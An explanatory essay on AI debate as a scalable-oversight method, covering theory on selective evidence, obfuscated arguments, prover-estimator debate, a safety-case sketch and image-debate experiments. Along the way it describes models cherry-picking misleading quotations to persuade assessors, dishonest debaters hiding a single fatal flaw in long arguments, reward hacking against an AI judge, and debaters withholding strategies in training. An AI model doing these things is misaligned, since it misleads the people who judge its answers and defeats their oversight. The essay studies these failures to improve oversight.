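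Kovařík and Carey conclude that debates with independent evidence come close to the truth long before the debaters have shown all of it. The device is a counterexample that meets their assumptions. Their conclusion holds when the remaining evidence is weak in total or evenly divided between the two sides. It fails when many weak fragments support the true answer and a few strong ones support the false answer, a situation that may be common in large archives.

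The judge can sometimes estimate how much is missing. If both debaters present their strongest evidence first, no hidden fragment can help a debater more than the last one that debater showed. Suppose those last fragments each changed the odds by a factor of at most 1.1, and only ten relevant fragments remain. Those ten could together change the odds by a factor of at most 2.6. But for the device, 994 reports remain, and for all the judge knows, each could change the odds by a factor of five. The rules also give debaters no reason to start with their best evidence, because the order doesn't affect the result.

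Kovařík and Carey's other favourable case involves features that take several turns to reveal. A debater might first establish which city a person lives in and only later the street. In the model, each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature, starting with the most significant, and so halves the range of possible values. They also assume known limits on how much each feature can change f. The limit is L/2 for the first feature, L/4 for the second, L/8 for the third and so on, for some constant L.

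An honest debater can then concentrate on the digits that matter most. After n(n + 1)/2 rounds, the error is at most L(n + 2)/2ⁿ⁺¹, which is about 19% of L after ten rounds and 0.6% after 55. Kovařík and Carey state a simpler bound of L/2^⌊√N⌋ after N rounds, but the last step of their proof has an algebra error, and the bound is too low for short debates. For nine rounds it gives 12.5% of L, but revealing the nine most important digits can leave an error of up to 22%.

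The result depends on the first few features mattering far more than the rest. The first ten account for 99.9% of the possible variation in f. A contract whose main clauses settle most disputes might come close to this. The sky image does not, because its pixels contribute about equally to a statistical pattern.

Real debates may have problems that the model leaves out. Kovařík and Carey mention judges who start with a biased view of which worlds are likely, debaters who threaten or bribe the judge, and debaters of unequal skill. Rewards that are not zero-sum could lead debaters to keep quiet about each other's faults. Kovařík and Carey also leave open which real debates have independent evidence or features of unequal importance, so a designer cannot tell from their theorems which kind of debate to expect.

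### What a judge can infer from silence

Economists have studied selective evidence for decades, mostly in markets. Suppose sellers have quality grades from A to E and can prove them at no cost. If buyers assume that a seller who shows no grade is average, sellers with an A will show theirs. That lowers the average among the silent sellers, so sellers with a B do better by showing theirs too. This continues until only the worst sellers stay silent, and buyers learn every grade even though nobody forced the sellers to reveal them.

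This works because buyers are sceptical. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, describes scepticism as assuming that any incomplete disclosure hides unfavourable evidence. He defines precisely what it means to expect a sender to have more evidence, and shows that this characterises greater scepticism. A receiver who expects more evidence responds less favourably to every message the sender could choose, whatever the receiver's own preferences. A judge should therefore be more suspicious of a gap in Bob's case if Bob has searched the whole archive than if he has seen only a few pages.

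In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. The parties in their model provide verifiable information, so they can withhold it but not invent it. If the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and knows both which facts matter and what the parties want, competition may be unnecessary, because the decision-maker's scepticism is enough to draw the information out. Without this knowledge and sophistication, competition is generally not enough. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for either.

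Debate is meant to fit the case of opposed interests, since one debater's gain is the other's loss. Whenever the judge believes something false, one debater would gain from correcting it and can do so by showing all the evidence. Kovařík and Carey's guarantee for questions that depend on at most N features relies on the same reasoning, with a limited number of turns. This reasoning fails when the evidence exceeds the budget. In the device example, Alice would gain from correcting the judge but cannot show enough passes.

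A small budget also gives the judge less reason to be suspicious of what a debater leaves out. A seller who hides a grade has no innocent excuse, but a debater who has shown only three of 900 passes has run out of turns. The judge must consider what the rules allowed the debater to show before drawing conclusions from an omission.

### The best rule for two arguments

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) asked how a judge should interpret evidence when the debaters can show very little of it. In their model, five aspects of a question each support either Alice or Bob, and the correct verdict goes to the side with at least three. Only the debaters know which side each aspect supports. A debater can show only aspects that support its own side and cannot lie about them. The judge can hear two arguments in total and announces in advance which combinations will win. The best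 rule is the one that gives the wrong verdict in the fewest of the 32 possible states of the world.

If only Alice may speak, an obvious rule is to let her win by showing any two aspects that support her. This rule is wrong in the ten states where exactly two aspects support her. A better rule requires the two aspects to come from the same group, either {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5}. If three or more aspects support Alice, at least two are in the same group, so she always wins when she should. She wins wrongly in only four states.

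If both debaters speak at the same time, with one argument each, the best rule makes five mistakes. If Bob replies after hearing Alice's argument, the best rule makes three. Glazer and Rubinstein give this example:

| Alice shows that this aspect supports her | Bob wins only if he shows that this one supports him |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

The judge wrongly rules for Alice when only aspects 1 and 2 support her, or only aspects 3 and 4. The judge wrongly rules against her when only aspects 1, 3 and 5 support her. In the other 29 states, the judge reaches the correct verdict after seeing one fact in favour of each side.

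The rule works because the judge also learns from what Bob does not show. If Alice shows aspect 1 and Bob replies with aspect 4, the judge infers that Bob could not show aspect 2 because it also supports Alice. Some aspects are better replies to aspect 1 than others, even though all five are equally important and independent. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that under every optimal rule, there are two aspects such that neither is a good enough reply to the other.

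They found signs that people reason in a similar way. They asked students in Tel Aviv to imagine debating whether education was improving in the world's capitals, against an opponent who had shown that it had deteriorated in Bangkok. The students could reply with evidence of improvement in Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City, and half of the 38 students chose Manila. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of a second group of 62 students chose Brussels. The students seem to have felt that skipping the nearest city would look like admitting that education had deteriorated there too.

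This intuition is too imprecise to produce the best rule. If the judge divides the five cities into the Far East and everywhere else, and requires Bob to reply with a city from the same group as Alice's, the rule leads to seven mistakes. The judge must also announce the rule and keep to it. Otherwise, the judge and debaters could settle into different habits that are consistent with each other and also lead to seven mistakes.

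Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a simpler rule from earlier work by Fishman and Hagerty. The judge puts the evidence in a fixed order and, when a debater shows an item, infers that all earlier items were unfavourable to that debater. In the device example, the judge could ask Bob for the earliest failure in the file. If he shows report 10, the judge infers that the first nine tests were passes. A sound device would produce nine passes and then a failure with a probability of 3.9%, and a defective one with a probability of 0.1%. The genuine failure Bob showed therefore favours the device being sound by about 40 to 1. This inference holds only if nobody sorted the reports by result and Bob has read the file.

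Glazer and Rubinstein mention one rule that produces no mistakes. Alice lists three aspects that she says support her, and Bob wins if he shows that one of them supports him. If she is right, she can list three aspects that do support her, and Bob cannot win. If she is wrong, at most two aspects support her, so any list of three includes one that Bob can show supports him. They set the rule aside because they wanted to study arguments and counterarguments, but it needs only one revelation because Alice may make a claim that could be false.

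The same method would let Alice win the debate about the device. She could list 700 test reports by number and claim that they are all passes. If the device were defective, it would have passed only about 500 tests, so her list would contain about 200 failures and Bob could win by revealing one. But the device passed 900 tests, so Alice can list 700 genuine passes, and none of the failures Bob can show are on her list.

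### Systems that cite their sources

AI developers encountered the problem of selective evidence when they began training language models to support their answers with quotations. A person who reads such an answer is like a judge who hears only one debater. In an early example, *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web and collect references, which helped people assess its answers. They warned that this procedure rewards a model for cherry-picking references that assessors will find convincing, even if those references do not fairly reflect the evidence.

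OpenAI saw early signs of this in the model's tendency to accept the assumptions built into a question. When asked whether a wish made in a dream will come true, the model answered that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". An unreliable source may explain this answer better than deliberate selection does, but OpenAI still expected the problem to grow. Its announcement said that citing sources would eventually not be enough, because a sufficiently capable model would choose sources that people find convincing.

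Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, took more care to ensure that quotations were authentic. Their system, DeepMind's GopherCite, could be restricted to quoting its sources word for word. Human raters found its answers plausible and supported by the quotation for 80% of the factual questions tested and 67% of the questions asking for explanations. But the raters did not judge whether the quotation was typical of the available evidence. Menick and colleagues reported that the system could select misleading evidence even from authoritative sources.

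Both systems are far weaker than current models, so we can't infer current rates from how often they misled people. But any model has the same incentive if people reward it for quotations without seeing what it left out. Rappoport's result gives readers a reason to be more sceptical as these systems get better at searching. A model that has searched thousands of pages has probably found evidence on both sides, so a one-sided answer from it should count for less than the same answer from a model that has seen a single article.

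Both research teams suggested debate as a possible remedy. *WebGPT* proposes a version in which models would learn to find evidence for and against a claim. An opponent could easily expose a quotation taken out of context or a study that its authors later withdrew. But if 90 studies find that a drug works and ten find that it does not, each model can quote three, and the reader is no better off than the judge who saw six test reports. To help the reader, the models would also have to make claims about all 100 studies that an opponent could disprove by citing a single study.

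## When the debaters cannot find the decisive fragment

An opponent can disprove a claim about 100 studies by citing one of them, but only if they know which one. When the debaters repeatedly divide a disputed total into parts, Bob needs the same kind of knowledge in every round, because he has to name a part that Alice got wrong. He may be unable to do this when the material is very large.

Bob may not have read all of the material, for example if it is the whole internet. He may also have no efficient way to search it. An index finds the pages that contain a given word, but a memo that contradicts Alice's claim about brake safety may mention only a part number. Or Bob may know that a total is wrong without knowing where the mistake is. An auditor who finds £100 less in a vault than the ledger shows knows there is an error, but may still have a million entries to check.

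### One mistake in a million tiles

Suppose Alice counts the galaxies in an image by running software on each of its million tiles. The software counts one galaxy too many in one tile, and neither debater knows which tile. Bob knows Alice's total is wrong because he has a reliable way to calculate the total for the whole image. But his method gives no counts for separate tiles, and the judge cannot follow it.

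The debaters halve the disputed area until one tile is left, which takes 20 rounds. In each round, Bob has to guess which half contains the mistake. If he guesses wrong once, all of Alice's numbers for the remaining area are true, and the judge opens a tile that she counted correctly. Bob reaches the miscounted tile only if he guesses right all 20 times, which has a probability of about one in a million, the same as if the judge had opened one tile at random.

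Now suppose that Alice's total is right and Bob falsely claims it contains a mistake. The judge again hears Bob admit that he cannot locate the mistake, and again opens a tile that Alice counted correctly. When her total is false, the judge would see something different in only about one debate in a million. A judge who sides with Alice after seeing one correct tile will therefore reward her for false totals, and a judge who sides with Bob will punish her for true ones.

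Bob could recount every tile, but if each took 1,000 tokens, this would cost $4,000 at Claude Opus 5.5's list price of $4 per million tokens. That may be acceptable for one important question, but training requires many debates. The results about how few bits a judge must read don't include this cost, because they assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

### Obfuscated arguments

Some arguments have so many steps that no debater could check them all. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem when people debated physics questions (*Debate update*, 2020). They chose judges who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. Even after they changed the rules to stop debaters from dodging questions or shifting the meaning of their words, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that was very hard to find.

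In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the argument has many steps and only a few are wrong. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Barnes and Christiano show how to construct such arguments in formal logic. Alice has to defend a false claim, F. She picks another statement, A, that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these two claims is false: the first if A is false, and the second if A is true. Unless Bob can find out whether A is true, he can only give each claim a 50% chance of being true. Alice then supports each claim with two more in the same way, using new statements that are also about 50% likely. Exactly one of the four new claims is false, and each is equally likely to be false. After 20 levels, she has about a million claims, only one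 of which is false.

Their example from cryptography uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime but does not find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that one of these statements is false. If he could reliably tell which, he could keep narrowing the range until he had factored the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time.

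Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate, because an honest debater could explain that a primality test is much easier to check than a search for factors. They found the dishonest physics arguments harder to tell apart from honest ones. Honest arguments about the same questions ran to around 30 statements before they were even half written out, and judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a final statement to favour the honest side. An expert may sense that the dishonest approach makes a problem needlessly messy, but that sense comes from having solved many similar problems and is hard to justify to a layperson in a debate.

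They believed they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied. This is worrying, but they supported the claim with examples rather than success rates and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would expose it when it is false. The argument must be either short enough to search or so robust that only many separate mistakes could make it wrong. This limits polynomial-time debaters to the complexity class MA, the problems whose written proofs a polynomial-time judge can check using random numbers. Debaters with unlimited computing power can use cross-examination to reach NEXP, a far larger class.

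### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate that limits the honest debater's work as well as the judge's. Suppose people could answer a question by following a procedure of T steps, some of which call for human judgment, and T grows only polynomially with the size of the question. Their theorem guarantees the following:

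- An honest debater can win with a number of steps on the order of T log T.
- The judge needs a fixed number of human judgments, however large T is.
- The honest debater's guarantee holds even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

The original result of Irving and colleagues, by contrast, assumed unlimited debaters and allowed the number of human judgments to grow polynomially with T.

Obfuscation fails here because Alice must write out the complete procedure in steps that a person could check. Bob can then redo each step and point to the first that is wrong. Alice could not use her argument about RSA-2048, since she would have to write out a check of up to about 10³⁰⁸ possible factors.

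The same paper deals with computations that involve chance, where Irving and colleagues had worried that a debater could choose the random outcomes that suited it. In Holland and colleagues' description of the protocol, each debater gets a random number between 0 and 1 from an independent copy of the other. The protocol adds the two numbers and keeps the part after the decimal point, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If either number is truly random and independent of the other, the result is random too, and a dishonest debater cannot influence it.

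The theorem still requires accurate predictions of human judgment and limited sensitivity to errors in that judgment, but its most restrictive requirement is the full written argument. For the million tiles, Alice would have to list every count and Bob to recount every tile, so the method would save only the judge's time. For a large program, the debater who wrote it would have to document how and why every piece works.

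An AI system may also reach an answer in far fewer steps than an argument people can check would need. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that such an argument may be too long for the system to write. If its length grew with the square of the computation's length, for example, a computation of a million steps would need an argument of a trillion steps. Debaters could then explore only part of the argument, as in repeated division, and the problem of obfuscation would return.

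### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a protocol in which the honest opponent does not have to locate the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks claims into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely the smaller claims are to be true. The debate works as follows:

1. Alice answers a question with yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small initial reward that is larger on average the more probability Bob gave to her answer.
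2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability, p, is too low (s = 1), too high (s = −1) or about right (s = 0). She then splits the claim into q smaller claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false among the smaller claims. The protocol draws one combination at random according to these probabilities, and works out whether it would make the larger claim true (v = 1) or false (v = 0).
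4. Alice receives s(v − p), multiplied by a weight for that round, and Bob loses the same amount.
5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and the next round is about Bob's probability for that claim.
6. In the last round, the claim is simple enough for a person to judge, and the person's verdict takes the place of v.

Alice therefore gains only by spotting that Bob's probabilities are inconsistent or wrong, and in which direction. The weights increase each round, so she can make up for earlier losses if she catches Bob in a later round.

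In the million-tile example, suppose Alice splits the disputed area into ten equal parts each time. Bob knows that exactly one tile is wrong but has no idea which.

| Tiles in the disputed part | Bob's probability that Alice's count for it is right |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0% |
| 100,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 99.99% |
| 10 | 99.999% |
| 1 | 99.9999% |

Bob's probabilities are consistent from one row to the next, so Alice gains nothing on average before the last round. If she then says that 99.9999% is too low, she nearly always gains a millionth of a point, but one time in a million she loses almost a whole point, so her average gain is zero. In ordinary repeated division, she would almost always have won.

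If Alice knew which tile was wrong, she could exploit Bob's ignorance by choosing a correct one. The proof therefore lets Bob consult Alice's strategy as he forms his probabilities. It shows that some Bob of limited size can produce probabilities that she cannot distinguish from the truth on average.

The main theorem compares Alice's rewards when she is honest and dishonest. Let d be the number of times the debaters split a claim, and let ρ measure how sensitive each claim is to errors in the smaller ones. If Alice knows the answer to every smaller claim and ρ is an accurate limit on this sensitivity, she can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. But for any strategy she adopts, there is a Bob who can hold her average reward to

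(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is an error that Bob can reduce by doing more work. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. This is a guarantee about average rewards in training, so the judge may still get individual questions wrong.

Bob's work grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q)/η², among other factors, where q is the number of smaller claims in each split. With ten claims, 2^(3q) alone is about a billion, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Bob needs only somewhat more computing power than Alice. The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to build Bob, because its procedure repeatedly compares his probabilities with the true answers. Developers would have to hope that training finds a suitable Bob without those answers.

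### What stability requires of a large query

The million-tile example also shows the protocol's main limitation. Suppose all of Alice's counts are right, but a dishonest Bob gives the same probabilities as before. Alice now gains a millionth of a point every time, whereas she broke even on average when her total was false. This difference is so small that training would need on the order of a million debates to detect it.

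The protocol is useful only when a claim doesn't depend so delicately on its parts, a condition called stability. Suppose somebody reads the fragments of a query and has a probability of at most ε of misreading any one of them. The errors may be related to one another in any way. A claim is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

probability that the errors change the answer ≤ ρ × ε

For example, suppose the claim is that most tiles contain a spiral galaxy, and two thirds of them do. Then ρ is 4, as in the earlier example of two thirds of the papers in a field. A 1% chance of misreading each tile can then make the answer wrong at most 4% of the time, whether the image has 100 tiles or a million.

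By contrast, a single misread tile can make the claim that every tile contains a galaxy look false when it is true. Even if each tile has only a one-in-a-million chance of being misread, the errors could fall so that exactly one tile is misread each time, making the answer always wrong. For this claim, ρ is a million. Exact totals and parity have the same weakness.

Splitting such a claim into ten parts at a time does not help, because ρ is then 10 at each of six levels, and 10⁶ is again a million. If ρ were 4 at each level, the product would be 4⁶, or 4,096.

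Debaters can sometimes make a claim more stable by leaving a margin. To show that more than half of all tiles contain a spiral galaxy, Alice could claim that more than 60% do in each of ten equal regions and ask the judge to require only nine of these claims to hold. If nine hold, more than 54% of all tiles contain a spiral galaxy. The conclusion can be overturned only if at least two claims fail, which reduces ρ from 10 to 5. But Alice must now defend 60% instead of 50%, and she needs a further margin each time she splits a region.

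If Alice has only unstable arguments, she will tend to lose even when she is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* presents this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. The paper suggests that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use the protocol for claims that rest on a lot of imprecise evidence. That may suit a review of scientific studies, but if a negligence claim depends on a single memo, the argument for it is neither mathematical nor stable unless a debater can find the memo.

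To guarantee that more than 95% of Alice's answers are right when ρ is 4 and d is 6, the theorem also requires that her knowledge of the smaller claims fail on no more than about one question in 1.6 million. The same limit applies to stability. The first version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects this by using the probability of each smaller claim on its own.

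### The safety-case sketch

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, works out what such an argument would need for a system trained by debate. The imagined system does research inside an AI company, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days, and runs in a data centre with no outside connection.

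The sketch compares debate with a process too large to run, which would write out every argument and counterargument and have simulated human judges assess every path. Developers would have to show that debate produces nearly the same answers as this process. Debate does not do this if obfuscated arguments can win, because the full process would expose flaws that the debaters miss. UK AISI hoped that prover-estimator debate would solve this problem. It published the sketch a month before the first version of the protocol, which contained the faulty theorem.

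Developers would also have to show that nearly the same answers are good enough, a claim that depends on stability. UK AISI did not know how to support this claim and left the space for evidence blank. The corrected theorem does not provide that evidence, because a proof about the protocol cannot show whether real research questions have stable arguments. Other parts of the case require people to judge the final claims without too much systematic error, and require evidence that the debaters have not held back good strategies during training.

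The sketch identifies another weakness that matters for large archives. A debater might use a term in different senses across smaller claims, and judges who see only the claims at the end would not notice. Cross-examination penalizes this inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate does not. UK AISI hoped that a future protocol could combine the two.

UK AISI concluded that nobody could yet make a strong safety argument of this kind. A researcher who commented on the sketch doubted that developers would know when the debaters had become good enough. The researcher expected debaters to keep improving with further training and the set of possible arguments to be too large to explore fully.

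### Attempts to train the debaters

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models with one to eight billion parameters to play prover-estimator debate. The debates were about multiple-choice questions on passages several thousand words long. The training did not work. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its prover hardly changed during training. In a sample debate from a trained three-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims had little to do with the larger ones they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout.

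Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, and argue that scale alone does not explain it. Their experiment cannot clearly separate the two explanations, because the models were tiny by current standards, and a model that cannot break a claim into relevant parts is not yet capable enough for the incentives to matter. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator on another AI model's verdicts about the smaller claims, whereas in the protocol a judge decides only the last of these claims. Their debates were shallow and had no planted hidden flaws, so they did not test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation. They acknowledge that their results do not refute it.

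Debate training has worked better on mathematics tasks. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers trained models on these tasks with rewards from an AI judge. When they trained a single model without an opponent, the judge's rewards kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked early and then fell. Training with debate reduced this problem. This suggests that an opponent can keep a judge's rewards closer to the truth, but results on mathematics tasks with known answers do not show whether debaters can find one false tile among a million.

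## Experiments with hidden images

The images hidden from the judge in these experiments have been small, and a computer can search some of them completely. The experiments mainly test whether a judge can tell what is in a picture from a few genuine fragments chosen by two opponents.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 in all, and shows light strokes on a black background.

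The judge was a small neural network, which they trained before any debate took place. It received images with all but six pixels hidden and learned to name the digit. The six were chosen at random from the nonzero pixels, which are the ones that form the strokes. They trained a second judge on four pixels. With random pixels from new images, the six-pixel judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time and the four-pixel judge 48.2%, compared with 10% for guessing. Neither judge learned anything further during the debates, which went as follows:

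1. The honest debater states the true digit, and the liar states any false one.
2. They take turns revealing one nonzero pixel each, until the judge has seen six (or four).
3. The judge gives each of the ten digits a score based on those pixels. The debater whose digit has the higher score wins, and the other eight scores don't count.

Irving and colleagues used a tree search program to choose each pixel for the debaters, which used no words and were not trained. Before every move, the program tried 10,000 possible continuations, ran the judge's network on the resulting pixels and concentrated on the continuations that worked best. The debaters could therefore test exactly how the judge would react to any pixels they might reveal. The search was still incomplete, because if a digit has 150 nonzero pixels, there are about 10 trillion orders in which to reveal six of them.

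The program played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies, and the honest debater won the image only if it defeated all nine. Taking the liar's best result from nine games also rewards luck in the search, so Irving and colleagues averaged three games for each lie. Without this averaging, the honest debater's win rate would have been 87.7% instead of 88.9% with six pixels, and 83.8% instead of 85.2% with four.

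| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest debater wins, no precommitment | Honest debater wins, precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Even with six pixels and precommitment, lying would have paid on about one image in nine.

### Why the liar must commit to one digit

In the version without precommitment, the liar never names a digit. The judge picks the digit with the highest score out of all ten, and the liar wins if that digit is wrong.

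Suppose the image is a 4, and the honest debater reveals a pixel that rules out a 7. A liar who has committed to 7 is now likely to lose, but one who has not committed can switch and reveal pixels that would also fit a 9. The honest debater must then rule out nine digits with only two or three pixels, instead of the single digit they would need to rule out under precommitment. A liar who must precommit still sees the whole image before choosing a digit, but cannot change it afterwards.

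Precommitment also reduced the advantage of moving second. With four pixels and no precommitment, the honest debater won 68.4% of the time when the liar moved first, but only 51.0% when it moved first itself, which is barely better than the judge's accuracy on random pixels. With precommitment, it won 86.7% and 83.8% of the time, so the gap shrank from about 17 percentage points to 3. Kovařík and Carey regard a large effect of speaking order as a warning sign.

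### Lies about eights and nines

When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread fairly widely over the ten digits. The lies that succeeded in debate were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9.

An 8 has strokes in most of the places where a 5 does, plus a few more, so almost any stroke pixel from a 5 is compatible with an 8. To refute the lie, the honest debater would have to reveal a black pixel where the 8 would have a stroke, but the rules allowed debaters to reveal only nonzero pixels. Irving and colleagues thought the pattern was probably an artefact of this restriction.

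The same problem could arise with larger material if the rules let debaters show what is there but not what is missing. For example, two debaters might disagree about whether a company serviced its brakes every month. If they may quote the entries in the maintenance log but not show its blank pages, the honest debater cannot prove that the company skipped March.

### Adding a single adviser

The judge was 59.4% accurate with randomly chosen pixels and 88.9% accurate with pixels chosen by debaters who could see the image. A single adviser who sees the image might choose equally useful pixels, but Irving and colleagues did not test one, so the result does not show that the judge needs two debaters.

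Researchers re-ran the formal image test with such an adviser in August 2026. In this test, programs debate before a judge who sees 4 of an image's 36 cells. The researchers used MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures called FashionMNIST, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They also made a harder, "whitened" version of each, in which all ten classes have the same average image and the same correlations between pixels. Only subtler patterns distinguish the classes in these versions.

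In consultancy, one adviser names a class and shows the four cells that make the judge most confident in it. The adviser picks whichever class it can make most convincing, rather than being assigned a false answer. In debate, the first debater names a class in the same way but reveals only two of the four cells. The opponent reveals the other two, choosing them to make the judge less confident in that class. In this version, the opponent does not have to defend a class of its own.

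There are only 58,905 ways to choose 4 cells out of 36, so the programs could work out the best play exactly. This removes the luck that affected the 2018 search.

The experiments used two measures of success. Selection accuracy is how often the adviser or first debater names the true class. Judge accuracy is how often the judge's own top choice, after seeing the four cells, is the true class. Selection accuracy is the main measure because developers would rely on the trained system's answers without running a debate.

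The judges in the first set of tests were trained on random cells and then frozen, so they did not adapt to the adviser or the debaters. The table gives selection accuracy at full strength, except in the last column, which gives the accuracy of a classifier that sees the whole image. The debate figures are for debaters who reveal one cell at a time.

| Images | Consultancy | Debate | Average over random cells | Whole image |
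|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.4% | 95.3% | 93.5% | 99.2% |
| MNIST, whitened | 72.0% | 93.3% | 94.7% | 99.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 72.6% | 79.6% | 79.4% | 90.5% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 50.6% | 73.6% | 72.5% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40.9% | 47.8% | 49.1% | 70.9% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.5% | 40.3% | 44.4% | 69.6% |

Debate beat consultancy on all six variants, by 4.8 to 22.9 points if the version with two turns is included. This supports the claim that an opponent makes an adviser more honest. However, on ordinary MNIST the judge was about as accurate with a single adviser (90.4%) as with two debaters (89.9%), and both figures were well above the 60.6% it reached with random cells. Most of the apparent benefit of debate in 2018 may therefore have come from letting someone who could see the image choose the cells.

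The judge is less accurate in debate partly because only four cells can be revealed, and the opponent uses two of them to weaken the case for the first debater's answer, which is usually correct. With a stronger opponent, the first debater generally named the true class slightly more often, but the judge's accuracy fell.

The judge could have learned much more from four cells. The researchers also tested a helper that took the whole-image classifier's answer and showed the judge the four cells that best supported it. With this helper, the judge came within 2.3 points of the classifier's accuracy on every variant.

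### Random fragments in a picture and in a book

The column headed "Average over random cells" comes from a much weaker adviser, which sees the whole image and knows how the judge reacts but cannot influence which cells the judge will see. Its best strategy is to name the class that would score highest on average over all 58,905 possible selections, and that class is usually the true one.

The researchers could vary the strength gradually between this consultant and the full-strength one by using a quantilizer, which picks at random from its best k options instead of always taking the best. A large k makes its choices nearly random, and k = 1 makes it as strong as possible. The consultant's selection accuracy fell as its strength rose, by 3.1 points on MNIST and by 22.8 on whitened MNIST, because a stronger consultant could find rare combinations of cells that made the judge confident in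 a false answer.

Debate prevented most of this decline. But at full strength, its selection accuracy ranged from 4.0 points below the average over random cells to 1.8 points above it. With both debaters equally strong, the advantage was never more than 2.9 points, even at the strength that suited debate best.

The researchers conclude that the opponent acted mainly as a regularizer, something that keeps a system from exploiting quirks in how it is scored. The first debater can't rely on a misleading combination of four cells if the opponent chooses two of them. This helps, but random selection provided about the same protection without an opponent. In theory, debate should do much more. On whitened FashionMNIST, debate reached 73.6%, although the image contained enough information for 97.0%.

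Random selection did well here because most parts of a small picture provide some evidence about the whole. The researchers point out that random lines from a book would seldom help answer a particular question, and that averaging over them might favour the wrong answer.

For example, suppose a book has 10,000 lines and only one reveals who sent a letter. A random selection of four lines has a 1 in 2,500 chance of including it. Otherwise, the judge must guess from the general tone, and if the tone suggests the wrong person, the judge's answers will be wrong on average. Debaters who know the book can show the judge the decisive line, so debate could have a much larger advantage over random selection, though a single honest adviser could too.

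Large images can resemble either case. A hundred random tiles are enough to estimate the number of galaxies in the sky reasonably well, but would almost certainly miss a single unusual object. The results with digits and clothes are more informative about the first kind of question than the second.

### Judges who learn how the game works

A frozen judge, like the judge in feature debate, treats the cells it sees as a random sample. To fix this, the researchers trained new judges on the cells that the consultant or debaters actually revealed. At every step, the programs searched for the best play against the current judge, and the researchers then updated the judge towards the true answer. Because the judge kept changing, the programs had to search less thoroughly than before. The consultant, for example, compared 1,296 selections of cells per image instead of all 58,905.

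The next table shows selection accuracy when the trained judge was also told which class the consultant or debaters had named. The researchers tried three scoring rules for debate, and the debate figures are for whichever did best.

| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST, whitened |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 94.4% | 75.5% |
| Debate, each side reveals two cells at once | 94.1% | 76.2% |
| Debate, sides alternate single cells | 88.9% | 67.5% |

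Debate no longer had a meaningful advantage. On CIFAR-10, it beat consultancy by about one point in a smaller test, a difference the researchers estimated was not statistically significant. On whitened FashionMNIST, training the judge coincided with a rise in the consultant's accuracy from 50.6% to 75.5%, slightly more than adding an opponent had achieved with the frozen judge. The less thorough search may account for part of that rise, since a weaker consultant finds fewer misleading combinations.

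The trained judges had mostly learned to believe whichever class the consultant named. This worked because the consultant risked a low score when the four cells could expose a false claim, so it usually did best by naming the true class. The researchers recommend checking, before comparing debate with consultancy, whether a single adviser already earns the highest reward by being honest. If so, an opponent has little left to correct.

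The researchers could not explain why alternating single cells worked worse than revealing two at once. The cause may be limited search. The programs that alternated single cells with trained judges considered only six candidate cells per turn. With frozen judges and exact search, the two versions were almost equally accurate.

Precommitment also caused a problem in a version where both debaters named a class before showing any cells and could name the same one. If the first debater named a class that no rival could beat, the opponent did best by agreeing. Neither could then gain anything from the cells, so they revealed uninformative ones. Judges that saw only the cells, and not the debaters' classes, fell to about 58% accuracy on MNIST, slightly worse than a frozen judge with random cells. The 2018 experiment avoided this by forcing one debater to lie.

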